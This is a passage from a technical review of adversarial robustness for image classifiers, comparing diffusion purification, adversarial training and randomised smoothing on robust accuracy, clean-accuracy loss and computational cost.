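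Liu and colleagues agree about the measurements but regard the protection as real. A defender can draw fresh noise for every query, and an attacker who knows the model still can't predict it. To test this, they had the attacker craft one perturbation against 128 known noise draws at once. It raised the classifier's loss much less than a perturbation made for a single known draw, and they concluded that no one direction works against every draw. This evidence is suggestive at best, because they used a one-step attack on 128 pictures, and a longer search might have found a perturbation that worked better across the draws.

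A simple inequality helps to separate the two positions. Let $W(\delta,\xi)$ be 1 if perturbation $\delta$ causes a wrong answer when the purifier draws noise $\xi$, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\max_{\delta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[W(\delta,\xi)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[\max_{\delta} W(\delta,\xi)\Big]$$

The left side is the success rate of the best attacker who must choose a perturbation before the noise is drawn, and the right side is the success rate of one who chooses it after seeing the noise. Real attackers can't see the noise first, so DiffPure's true robustness is probably higher than the known-noise figure. It is no higher than the accuracy under current attacks. For Yuezhang and Wei's CIFAR-10 model, these limits are about 24% and 59%, and stronger attacks could lower either one.

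Gradient masking accounts for the gap between the upper figure and the true value, and unpredictability accounts for the rest of the gain. Neither team's experiments show where in the range the true value lies, so they don't justify attributing the whole gain to masking or counting all of it as protection.

The protection also depends on how the defender generates the noise. Computers usually produce random numbers from a starting value, or seed, and Liu and colleagues point out that an attacker who learns the seed knows all the noise.

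### One purification, any of ten, or most of ten

DiffPure purifies a picture once and classifies the result. Most researchers tested it the same way, with one run per finished adversarial picture, and recorded whether the classification was correct. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu object in *DiffBreak* (2025) that purification is random, so one run is weak evidence about a picture that the system classifies correctly on some runs and wrongly on others. An attacker may be able to submit such a picture again if the first attempt fails.

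The evaluation also included two tests that purify each input ten times. In the worst-case test, introduced with an earlier attack called DiffHammer, the attack succeeds if the classifier gets any of the ten purified copies wrong. In the other test, the defender classifies all ten copies and takes a majority vote.

The rules can give very different results for the same picture. Suppose each purification independently leads to a particular wrong answer with the probability in the first column:

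| Chance of error per purification | At least one of ten wrong | At least six of ten wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 0.01% |
| 40% | 99% | 17% |
| 60% | 99.99% | 63% |

Voting almost eliminates occasional errors, but it doesn't help with a picture that is misclassified after most purifications. Under the worst-case rule, a picture with occasional errors scores almost as badly as one that the attacker causes to be misclassified every time.

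Kassis and colleagues ran AutoAttack for up to 100 steps with exact gradients, limiting perturbations to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. They used ten purifications per picture on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet. WideResNet is a convolutional network and DeiT-S is a transformer.

| Purifier and classifier | Clean accuracy without voting | Worst case | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DiffPure, WideResNet-70-16 | 89.06% | 17.19% | 39.45% |
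| CIFAR-10, GDMP, WideResNet-70-16 | 91.80% | 7.03% | 16.80% |
| ImageNet, DiffPure, WideResNet-50-2 | 74.22% | 12.11% | 29.69% |
| ImageNet, DiffPure, DeiT-S | 73.63% | 21.09% | 32.81% |
| ImageNet, GDMP, DeiT-S | 69.14% | 20.70% | 32.83% |

The 17.19% does not replace the 46.84%, because it measures something different on a larger classifier. Its test is also stricter than "any of ten" suggests. The test purifies the picture ten times at every attack step and stops at the first error, so a picture may have to be classified correctly after as many as 1,000 purifications to count as robust. When Kassis and colleagues instead purified only the final attacked picture 20 times and counted any error as a success for the attack, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 30.86%. That attack was shorter and the classifier smaller, so the change of rule may not explain the whole difference.

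Better gradients explain part of the fall. Under the worst-case rule, the earlier DiffHammer study measured 36.91% with an ordinary PGD attack. Kassis and colleagues found several errors in existing attack code. Some programs averaged over too few random draws, and others made rounding errors, so the backward calculation used slightly different time steps from the forward one.

Their gains on a single purification are less clear. They report lowering DiffPure's accuracy from 62.11% to 48.05%, but the 62.11% is for a version whose diffusion model Liu's team had trained to resist attacks. The ordinary DiffPure had already scored 48.93% in Liu's longer test. The better gradients did make the attack much faster, since it needed only ten steps instead of 200 to reach that level.

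The samples are also small. Kassis and colleagues tested 256 images per dataset, so the margin of error is about five percentage points on the 17.19% figure and six on the 39.45% figure.

The voting figure is the better measure of what purification can do. A vote over many draws behaves much like the average that EOT attacks, so the attacker no longer has to guess the outcome of a single draw. DiffPure still kept 39.45% accuracy, which suggests that part of its robustness is real. However, the best adversarially trained network on RobustBench has 73.71%, and such a network scores the same under all these rules because it gives the same answer every time. The vote protects only against small changes to individual pixels, and smooth, low-frequency changes defeat it almost completely.

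### Why purified pictures need not be natural

Kassis and colleagues also dispute the reason for expecting purification to work. Their argument has these steps:

1. A purifier should return a natural picture close to its input. If the denoising were perfect, the probability of output $\hat{x}$ for input $x$ would be

$$\Pr(\hat{x}\mid x) \;\propto\; p(\hat{x})\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\alpha\,\|\hat{x}-x\|_2^2}{2(1-\alpha)}\right)$$

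   where $p$ is the distribution of natural pictures and $\alpha$ is the noise constant at $t^*$. The first factor favours natural pictures and the second favours ones near the input. An output that is unnatural should therefore be very unlikely.
2. Perfect denoising would require the exact score, the direction in which a picture becomes more probable. Nobody knows the exact score, so the purifier relies on a neural network's estimate.
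3. Neural networks make mistakes that an attacker can exploit, and this one is no exception. Each denoising step starts from a picture that still depends on the input, so the attacker can influence every estimate.
4. The gradient through the purifier shows how to change the input so that the outputs are misclassified more often. By following it, the attacker steers the denoising network instead of trying to slip a perturbation past it.

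If this is right, the formula in step 1 offers no protection, because the attacker has made the network behave differently from how the formula assumes.

Kassis and colleagues support the argument with a theorem, but it proves less than they claim. They describe the attack as optimising the denoiser's weights, when it changes only the input and the weights stay fixed. The proof shows that averaged gradients point towards inputs whose outputs are misclassified more often, but not that a successful input exists within the budget or that the outputs stop looking natural. Even a perfect denoiser's outputs depend on its input, and a natural output can still belong to the wrong class.

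The experiments are better evidence, and in them the standard attack was enough when it followed the exact gradient. DiffHammer and DiffAttack were built on the idea that purifiers project pictures back onto natural ones, so attackers might need special methods to get around them. With correct gradients, DiffHammer left DiffPure with 38.28% accuracy under majority vote, while DiffAttack and the standard attack each left it with 39.45%. On ImageNet, DiffAttack did worse than the standard attack by more than nine points.

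### The collapse of MimicDiffusion

MimicDiffusion, the purifier that starts from pure noise and uses the attacked image only as a guide, had the most impressive published results. Its reported robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 were 92.67% and 92.26% with two classifiers, about as high as a good purifier's clean accuracy.

The input affects the output only through the guidance, which is itself a gradient, so an attacker has to differentiate that gradient to find out how a change to the input affects the answer. Standard software does not do this by default, and Kassis and colleagues concluded that the original evaluation had left out the only path from the input to the answer. The attack used a signal that contained almost no information about the picture.

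With that path restored and 128 purifications per picture, accuracy was 25.78% and 27.73% under majority vote, and 2.73% and 4.3% in the worst case. MimicDiffusion did worse than DiffPure under a vote, even though it had 128 votes per picture and DiffPure had ten. The missing path was a clear case of gradient masking, caused by a default setting in the software.

### Limits on the attacker

A defender can object that these tests assume an unusually well-placed attacker. A login system may block someone after ten failed attempts, which was the original reason for testing ten purifications. Kassis and colleagues answer that spam filters and phishing detectors often let a sender submit the same content as many times as they like. Where the defender can count attempts, the single-purification figure, still only about 46–49% on CIFAR-10, is closer to the risk from one try.

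Computing time is another obstacle for the attacker. Liu's team needed about seven days on eight high-end graphics cards to run its long attack on 1,024 ImageNet pictures, and it argues that attacks on larger pictures need much more computation. But the run averaged about 1.3 hours of one card's time per picture, which is manageable for an attacker who needs only one picture to work.

An attacker may also lack the model's weights. Li and colleagues tested their purifier, ADBM, against perturbations transferred from other models and against attackers who could only query the model. They considered the results encouraging for practical use. Kassis and colleagues suggest giving the purifier private random behaviour that attackers cannot copy, but warn that this could become another form of gradient masking.

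### How a 2026 purifier was tested

Nguyen and colleagues used Lee and Kim's procedure to test NADD, which combines heavy noise with guidance. NADD needs fewer than 38 denoising steps, so they could compute full gradients. On 512 CIFAR-10 images attacked using PGD with EOT, accuracy was 59.52% with the smaller WideResNet and 60.01% with the larger one, about 9 to 13 points above Lee and Kim's figures for DiffPure. Lee and Kim's improved purifier, which runs eight rounds with gradually increasing noise, reached 55.82% and 56.88%.

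NADD seems to beat adversarial training under AutoAttack but not under PGD. In Nguyen's comparison with the smaller classifier, NADD scored 71.09% under AutoAttack and 59.52% under PGD, while the best adversarially trained network scored 63.38% and 66.01%. Because NADD is randomised, its lower score is the one to use, which puts adversarial training ahead.

On ImageNet, Nguyen and colleagues report 44.23% accuracy under AutoAttack and call it a record for both purification and adversarial training. The adversarially trained networks in their comparison scored at most 39.11%, but the robust Swin-L network that Reznik's team tested reaches 62.3% at the same budget, with a larger and more modern architecture. AutoAttack is also likely too weak here, as it was on CIFAR-10.

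NADD's main results include neither the worst-case test nor a majority vote, so its scores are comparable with Lee and Kim's 46.84% for DiffPure, not with the 17.19% or 39.45%. The any-of-ten rule lowered DiffPure's score the most because of its randomness, and NADD also adds a good deal of randomness. Nguyen and colleagues leave attacks tailored to NADD for future work.

### Adding adversarial training

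Training the purifier against attacks, as ADBM does, can make purification less dependent on randomness. Liu and colleagues developed a similar method, adversarial denoising diffusion training (ADDT), which alternates between searching for perturbations that make a fixed classifier misclassify the denoised image and training the diffusion model to remove them.

Diffusion models are trained to remove Gaussian noise, but adversarial perturbations are not Gaussian. ADDT therefore rearranges a sample of Gaussian noise to follow the perturbation's pattern, putting the largest noise value where the perturbation is largest, the second largest where it is second largest, and so on.

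ADDT raised DiffPure's accuracy from 48.93% to 55.76% under the long attack on CIFAR-10, with no loss of clean accuracy. It also helped when the attacker knew all the noise, so the improvement did not come only from hiding the noise from the attacker. On ImageNet, ADDT raised accuracy under the long attack only from 35.31% to 35.83%. Liu and colleagues think a larger model and more training data might help.

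The other option is to put an ordinary purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier. Nie and colleagues report that this combination improved robust accuracy under AutoAttack for both l-infinity and l2 budgets. Their evaluation used the same adjoint gradients that had inflated DiffPure's own score, so the size of the improvement is unreliable.

Combining purification with an adversarially trained classifier may help, since purification shrinks a typical perturbation and such a classifier should cope much better than a standard one with what remains. But purification also alters images in ways the classifier did not train on. Räber's team found that a compressor with realistic-looking output lowered the accuracy of every robust model behind it. Kassis and colleagues tested DiffPure with an adversarially trained classifier only against low-frequency changes, which reduced accuracy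 to 0.78%. The combination still lacks a test with exact gradients at the standard perturbation budget.

### Guarantees from denoised smoothing

All the figures so far are upper bounds that a better attack could lower. Randomised smoothing gives a lower bound that no attack can break, although only for small changes. The defender adds independent bell-shaped noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. Suppose the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the most common answer has probability $p$, which must be above one half. Then no change with an l2 size below

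$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the outcome. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so that 90% gives 1.28 and 99% gives 2.33. The idea is that a small change to the input only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap, and the share of votes for any answer can change only by a limited amount.

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy pictures, so denoised smoothing cleans each noisy copy before classifying it. In 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used a ready-made diffusion model as the denoiser, and Yuezhang and Wei describe the resulting certified robustness as non-trivial. The proof treats the denoiser and the classifier as one black box, so the guarantee holds even if an attacker can steer the denoiser, and DiffBreak's argument does not apply to it.

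DiffPure with a majority vote is almost the same system, which makes it possible to work out what a guarantee would cover. At $t^* = 0.1$, its noise amounts to a $\sigma$ of about 0.17 when colour values run from 0 to 1. The defender has to estimate $p$ by voting, and a small number of votes says little about it. If all $n$ votes agree, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that $p$ is at least $0.001^{1/n}$:

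| Votes, all in agreement | Lowest plausible $p$ | Guaranteed l2 radius |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.0005 |
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 0.42 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 0.54 |

Ten unanimous votes guarantee almost no robustness. Covering the common CIFAR-10 l2 budget of 0.5 takes thousands of votes, and is possible only for pictures on which the votes are unanimous or nearly so. The guarantee falls far short of the l-infinity budget of 8/255, which allows changes with an l2 size of up to 1.74. More noise would extend the guaranteed radius but also destroy more of the picture.

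The guarantee does not apply to DiffPure in its usual form, which classifies a single purified copy. Liu and colleagues explain that the loss averaged over many random draws may change smoothly with the input, while the loss for any one draw can still rise steeply in some direction. Kassis and colleagues add that many changes too faint for people to notice are larger than the certified radius, so a certified system can still fail against them.

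## Clean accuracy: what each defence takes from ordinary inputs

Most systems receive far more ordinary inputs than attacked ones, so a small loss of clean accuracy can outweigh a large gain in robustness. The best data on this loss concern adversarial training.

### Adversarial training against undefended models

For VanillaBench, Bunzel compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with undefended baselines: the best and median published results for each dataset, the best result as of the year the robust model appeared, and a network with the same or a similar architecture. The table gives the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points.

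| Dataset and budget | Models | Average clean accuracy | Loss against the best | Against the median | Against a matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, l2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

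Using the best result of the same year changes the averages by at most 0.12 points, because undefended classifiers had reached their current records by 2020 on the CIFAR datasets and by 2022 on ImageNet.

The ten most robust models in each row lose less clean accuracy than the average. They fall short of the best undefended result by 5.9 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 5.7 at the l2 budget, 21.2 on CIFAR-100 and 13.1 on ImageNet. The ImageNet comparison is harsh because the record holder, CoCa, was also trained on billions of images outside ImageNet. The loss is 4.6 points when measured against the median undefended model. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those from 2024.

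For 94 models, Bunzel found no published undefended accuracy for the exact architecture and used a related network's accuracy instead. For example, WideResNet-40-8 stands in for the much larger WideResNet-70-16.

The proxies for CIFAR-100 seem to be wrong. The most robust model has 75.13% clean accuracy, and Bunzel puts it 20.21 points below its proxy. The proxy's accuracy would then be 95.34%, the same figure the benchmark uses for WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10. An undefended WideResNet-28-10 gets 80.75% on CIFAR-100, only 5.6 points more than the robust model. The average loss of 17.5 points is therefore probably too high. The 14.0 points from exact matches is a better estimate, although it comes from only ten models.

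Other choices make the losses look smaller. The ImageNet baselines use weights from an older training recipe, although better weights exist, which may be why one robust model beats its own baseline by 0.39 points. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR models at 8/255 were trained on extra data.

### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that some loss may be unavoidable, and constructed an example in which they could prove it. Each input has a label $y$, either +1 or −1 with equal probability, and $d+1$ features:

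$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \ldots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

$\mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$ is a bell curve with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1. If $p = 0.95$, the strong feature $x_1$ matches the label 95% of the time. If $\eta = 0.03$, a single faint feature is barely better than a coin toss, but the average of 10,000 of them has mean $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

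Suppose an attacker has an l-infinity budget of 0.06. If the label is +1, the attacker subtracts 0.06 from every faint feature, which moves their average from about 0.03 to about −0.03. The accuracy of the classifier that relies on them falls from 99.9% to 0.1%. The attacker cannot change the sign of $x_1$ with the same budget, so a classifier that uses only $x_1$ keeps its 95% accuracy under attack.

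Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier escapes this choice:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p} \times \text{clean error}$$

With $p = 0.95$ the factor is 19, so a classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19%.

The factor arises because an attacked input with a correct strong feature looks just like a clean input with a misleading one. In both cases, $x_1$ and the faint features indicate opposite classes. Following the faint features gives the right answer for the 5% of clean inputs with a misleading strong feature, but the wrong answer for the 95% of attacked inputs with a correct one. More training data would not help, since even a classifier built from the exact distribution would face the same trade-off.

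Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, deny that real pictures resemble this example. They measured the l-infinity distance between the closest pictures from different classes, leaving aside a handful of duplicates and very noisy pictures:

| Dataset | Usual budget | Closest pair within the training set | Closest test and training pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
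| Handwritten digits | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Subset of ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Suppose that pictures from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, and that a classifier assigns each input to the class containing the nearest possible picture. If an attacker moves a cat picture by less than $r$, it is still less than $r$ from a cat and more than $r$ from every picture in another class. The classifier therefore has perfect clean and robust accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the closest pair from different classes is 54 brightness steps apart, so $r$ is 27 steps, over three times the usual budget. In Tsipras's example, there is no such gap because the bell curves of the two classes overlap. The proof also applies only when the budget is at least as large as the distance between the class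 averages.

But this shows only that a robust and accurate classifier exists. Constructing it would require every possible cat picture, not just the few thousand in a training set, and Yang and colleagues accept that their measurements do not establish what happens across the whole distribution. Separation is also easy to achieve under the l-infinity norm, because two pictures are far apart if they differ greatly in a single colour value. Bartoldson's study found that perturbations within 8/255 sometimes change what people see, so keeping the classifier's answer the same is not always correct.

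*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of artificial tasks, each of which has a perfectly robust classifier. An accurate ordinary classifier is easy to learn for these tasks, but a robust one may not be learnable from the same amount of data.

### Overfitting and limited data

If a classifier can be both accurate and robust, current training methods fail to find one. Yang and colleagues suspect that poor generalisation is the reason. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.84% of clean training images correctly but 83.51% of clean test images, while an ordinary network scored 100% on the training images and 93.81% on the test images.

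Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, raised one TRADES network's clean accuracy on house numbers from 91.85% to 94.10% and its accuracy under PGD from 54.37% to 62.41%. It recovered little of the lost clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, a harder dataset, where the best TRADES network with dropout reached 86.43%, still more than seven points below the ordinary network.

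In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues show how correct extra examples can make a model worse when data are scarce. Their example is a linear model with three weights. The true weights are (1, 0, 5), and the only training input is (0, 0, 1), with a correct output of 5. Many sets of weights give that output, and the training method picks the smallest, (0, 0, 5).

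Now add the input (1, 1, 0), with its correct output of 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples are (0.5, 0.5, 5). The error in the first weight has halved, but the second weight, which was right, is now wrong by 0.5. If the first feature has an average square of 1 across ordinary inputs and the second has 10, and the two are uncorrelated, the average squared error rises from 1 to

$$1 \times 0.5^2 + 10 \times 0.5^2 = 2.75$$

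Another example, such as (1, −1, 0), would determine all three weights exactly and remove the error. Adversarial training may cause a similar error because perturbed pictures add correct constraints, but too few to determine the whole function, and the network fits them at the expense of its broader pattern.

If this account is right, the loss of clean accuracy should shrink as the training set grows, and Raghunathan and colleagues found that it did on CIFAR-10. Tsipras and colleagues had earlier found nearly the opposite. Adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially for handwritten digits, and reduced it as their number grew. Both findings could be right, because Min and colleagues proved in a simplified setting that, when perturbations are small, the gap between adversarially trained and standard models can first widen and then close as training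 data is added.

Raghunathan and colleagues also tested a remedy called robust self-training, in which an ordinary network labels extra pictures and adversarial training then uses them alongside the original ones. With 500,000 extra pictures, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 87.3% to 91.8%, and accuracy under PGD rose from 45.8% to 58.5%. The same pictures also raised an ordinary network's clean accuracy from 95.2% to 96.4%, so the gap in clean accuracy between the two networks fell from 7.9 points to 4.6.

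The effect of adversarial training also depends on the kind of perturbation. In the same study, training against the worst of ten random rotations and shifts raised clean accuracy slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%. Overall, the evidence suggests that limited data and imperfect training are the main causes of the accuracy loss on photographs, but a defender choosing among existing networks still has to accept that loss.

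### Mixing a robust and an ordinary classifier

A defender can recover some clean accuracy without further training by running two existing networks together. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, combine the class probabilities $g_i$ of an ordinary network with the probabilities $h_i$ of a robust one:

$$(1-\alpha)\,g_i(x) + \alpha\,h_i(x), \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} \le \alpha \le 1$$

This works because robust networks are usually much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. Ordinary networks under attack are often extremely confident in wrong answers, so Bai and colleagues ignore the ordinary network's confidence and give its top class a probability of 1. The robust network overrides that class only if it gives its own top class a probability higher by more than $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$.

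If $\alpha$ is 0.6, that margin is 0.67. Suppose the robust network mistakes a clean picture of a truck for a ship, with probabilities of 0.5 for "ship" and 0.3 for "truck". Its margin of 0.2 is below 0.67, so the ordinary network's correct answer wins. Suppose an attack then makes the ordinary network answer "ship", while the robust network gives "truck" 0.85 and "ship" 0.05. The robust network's margin is now 0.8, so "truck" wins again.

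MixedNUTS also exaggerates the robust network's differences in confidence. It rescales the network's raw scores to mean 0 and variance 1, then transforms each rescaled score $z$ as follows:

$$u = \mathrm{Clamp}(z + c), \qquad \text{new score} = s\,|u|^{k}\,\mathrm{sign}(u)$$

The clamp pushes low scores towards zero, and an exponent $k$ above 1 enlarges high scores more than low ones. This widens the gap between the top two scores when it is already large and narrows it when it is small. A search over 512 combinations of $s$, $k$ and $c$ takes under ten seconds on a laptop, but it needs scores from an attack on the robust network, which takes longer.

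The resulting systems have these accuracies at the usual l-infinity budgets:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.08% | 41.80% |
| ImageNet | 81.48% | 58.50% |

On CIFAR-100, the mixture gained 7.86 points of clean accuracy over the best single robust network and lost 0.87 points of robust accuracy. It loses some robustness because an attacker can now succeed by shrinking the robust network's margin without changing its answer. Giving the top class a probability of 1 also removes the ordinary network's gradient, which could hide weaknesses. Bai and colleagues strengthened AutoAttack to get around this, so the robust accuracy figures depend on how well those changes work.

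### What purification removes

DiffPure's clean accuracy falls as the noise level rises. On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues measured 91.03% at $t^* = 0.075$ and 89.02% at $t^* = 0.1$. RobustBench's undefended network of the same architecture has 94.78%, so DiffPure lowers accuracy by about 3.8 points at the lower noise level and 5.8 at the higher one. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) lists similar figures, 91.38% and 89.23%, for what appear to be the same two settings.

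The noise hides fine detail first. At $t^* = 0.1$, its standard deviation on each colour value is 41 brightness steps, so it will usually hide a 30-step difference between a single pixel and its surroundings. Averaged over a patch of 100 pixels, the noise falls to about 4 steps, so a patch 30 steps darker than its surroundings remains obvious. Large shapes and areas of colour therefore survive, while thin edges, fine texture and small parts may not. The diffusion model replaces the lost detail with plausible detail, which may belong to another class. In a picture 32 pixels wide, the difference between a cat and a dog can be only a few pixels around the ears, and small print is likely to be affected even more.

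In Nie and colleagues' tests on faces, raising $t^*$ from 0.4 to 0.5 added noise but lowered the glasses classifier's clean accuracy only from 93.87% to 93.77%. On ImageNet at $t^* = 0.15$, DiffPure with a ResNet-50 had 67.79% clean accuracy, about eight points below the undefended network. Adversarially trained ResNet-50s in the same comparison had between 55.62% and 67.38%, so purification reduced clean accuracy no more than adversarial training did.

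Some of the loss is random because each run hides different details and fills them in differently, so combining several runs can correct occasional mistakes. Lee and Kim found that, with 200 steps of noise on CIFAR-10, combining 40 runs raised clean accuracy by 8.17 points over a single run and left robust accuracy about the same. Purifying a picture several times in succession instead lowers clean accuracy with each round.

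Guidance, which pulls the purified picture back towards the input, also preserves detail. Lee and Kim's tests of GDMP on CIFAR-10 show what this does to robustness:

| Guidance | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 38.44% |
| Squared distance | 89.96% | 24.06% |
| Visual similarity | 93.75% | 6.88% |

The strongest result on clean pictures comes with almost no robustness, probably because the guidance restores the perturbation along with the detail.

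### What preprocessing removes

Fixed transformations also remove fine detail, and stronger settings remove more of it. The table gives the drop in clean accuracy on ImageNet. The JPEG figures are derived from the SHIELD experiments, and the others from Guo and colleagues, who trained a separate ResNet-50 for each transformation.

| Transformation | Clean cost in points |
|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 90 | 0.8 |
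| JPEG, quality 50 | 3.3 |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 7.9 |
| Image quilting | 6.3 |
| Total variation minimisation | 9.7 |
| Averaging over crops | 10.6 |

Averaging predictions from quilting and total variation minimisation raised clean accuracy to 72.38%, reducing the loss to 3.6 points. Averaging helps because, as with purification, different versions of a picture lose different details. The loss also varies between networks and was much larger on the small EfficientNetB0 in Mukta's tests.

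### How many attacks justify the loss

A self-driving car, as Yang and colleagues point out, will mostly meet regular street signs and only rarely adversarial ones. Whether a defence raises overall accuracy depends on the share of inputs that are attacked. Write $c$ for the clean cost and $r$ for the accuracy gained on attacked inputs, both in percentage points. The defence breaks even when the attacked share is

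$$q^* = \frac{c}{c+r}$$

If an undefended CIFAR-10 model has 96.0% accuracy on clean inputs and 0% under attack, and a robust model has 93.6% and 75.28%, the robust model is 2.4 points less accurate on clean inputs and 75.28 points more accurate on attacked ones. It therefore classifies more inputs correctly overall when more than 3.1% of them are attacked. If 10 of 1,000 inputs are attacked, the undefended model classifies about 950 correctly and the robust one about 934. If 50 are attacked, the figures are 912 and 927.

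The same calculation for other defences, against the same undefended model, gives very different thresholds:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 69.71% | 1.1% |
| Adversarial training with MeanSparse | 93.6% | 75.28% | 3.1% |
| DiffPure, majority vote of ten | 91.02% | 39.45% | 11.2% |

These break-even thresholds are rough because the networks, test sets and attacks differ. Kassis and colleagues tested DiffPure on only 256 images, so its threshold could be anywhere from about 4% to 18% from the margin of error on clean accuracy alone. MeanSparse's threshold is 3.2% when calculated with its corrected robust accuracy of 73.10%.

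The choice of undefended model matters more. RobustBench's top CIFAR-10 network breaks even with the leaderboard's undefended network when 1.5% of inputs are attacked, but with the best undefended result on record when 7.3% are. The top network has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. MixedNUTS scores 1.5 points higher on ordinary inputs and 4.0 points lower on attacked ones, so it gets more answers right overall unless more than about 27% of inputs are attacked. MixedNUTS is therefore the better choice for a defender who expects mostly ordinary inputs and can run two networks.

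Whether JPEG compression makes up for the clean accuracy it loses depends almost entirely on what the attacker knows. In the SHIELD tests, JPEG at quality 90 breaks even when 1.6% of inputs are attacked with iterated FGSM, but those perturbations took no account of compression. An adaptive attacker can reduce accuracy behind JPEG to almost zero, which makes even a 0.8-point loss of clean accuracy hard to offset.

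All these thresholds weight every mistake equally. If a mistake on an attacked input does ten times as much damage as an ordinary one, the gain $r$ counts ten times as much, and the threshold for adversarial training falls from 3.1% to 0.3%.

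## Computation: paying at training or on every query

Adversarial training requires most of its computation before the first query, while diffusion purification requires most of its computation each time a query arrives. Which takes more in total depends on how many images the system will process.

### Counting the passes

In a forward pass, a network computes its answer for a picture. The backward pass computes gradients in two parts, each taking about as much computation as a forward pass. One part carries the error signal back through the layers towards the picture, and the other determines how to adjust each layer's weights. Ordinary training does both, so each picture takes the equivalent of about three forward passes.

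An attack leaves the weights alone and can skip the second job, so each PGD step takes the equivalent of two forward passes. Bartoldson and colleagues count ten-step training with the TRADES loss like this:

| Operation | Forward passes |
|---|---|
| Output on the clean picture, for the attack to push away from | 1 |
| Ten PGD steps | 20 |
| Outputs on the clean and attacked pictures, for the loss | 2 |
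| Full backward pass through both pictures | 4 |
| Total | 27 |

The total is nine times the three passes of ordinary training. (One pass is redundant, because the software could reuse the first clean output.) Mądry's loss uses only the attacked picture, so it takes 20 + 3 = 23 passes. With $k$ attack steps, the cost relative to ordinary training is

$$\text{Mądry's loss: } \frac{2k+3}{3} \qquad\qquad \text{TRADES: } \frac{2k+7}{3}$$

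Mądry's seven-step training therefore takes 5.7 times as much computation as ordinary training.

Figures from another study support the count. Debenedetti and colleagues report that a WideResNet with 36 million parameters uses 10.5 billion floating-point operations (FLOPs, single additions or multiplications) per forward pass, or about 292 per parameter. Twenty-seven passes would take about 7,900 per parameter, close to the 7,822 that Bartoldson's team measured. The two teams disagree about how much TRADES adds. Debenedetti's team puts the increase at 30% with one attack step and 8% with ten, because it counts only one extra forward pass, while the formulas above give 80% and 17%.

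### Single-step and free training

Computing Mądry's loss with one attack step instead of seven reduces the number of passes from 17 to 5, or by 71%. In Wong's CIFAR-10 experiments, using one step lowered robust accuracy by at least 4.6 points. Single-step training can also collapse through catastrophic overfitting, but checking one batch per epoch with a stronger attack can detect this with very little extra computation.

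"Free" adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced in 2019, saves computation by using each backward pass to update both the perturbation and the weights. A full backward pass already carries the error signal almost all the way to the picture, so it can supply the gradient for the attack too. The method repeats this update $m$ times on the same batch and cuts the number of epochs by a factor of $m$ to compensate. If $m$ is 8, for example, 200 epochs become 25, and the total computation is the same as for 200 epochs of ordinary training.

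The drawback is that the perturbation gets only one update for each version of the weights, so the network trains against a less thorough attack. Training also repeats the same images several times in a row and makes fewer passes through the whole dataset.

### What more computation buys

Bartoldson and colleagues studied how far adversarial training could get with larger networks and more data. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 pictures, few of which were repeated during training. The pictures came from seven generators of different quality, measured by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is zero when they match. The study took 238 training runs and over $10^{22}$ FLOPs.

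They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test pictures. With their fitted values, and slightly rearranged, it is

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}$$

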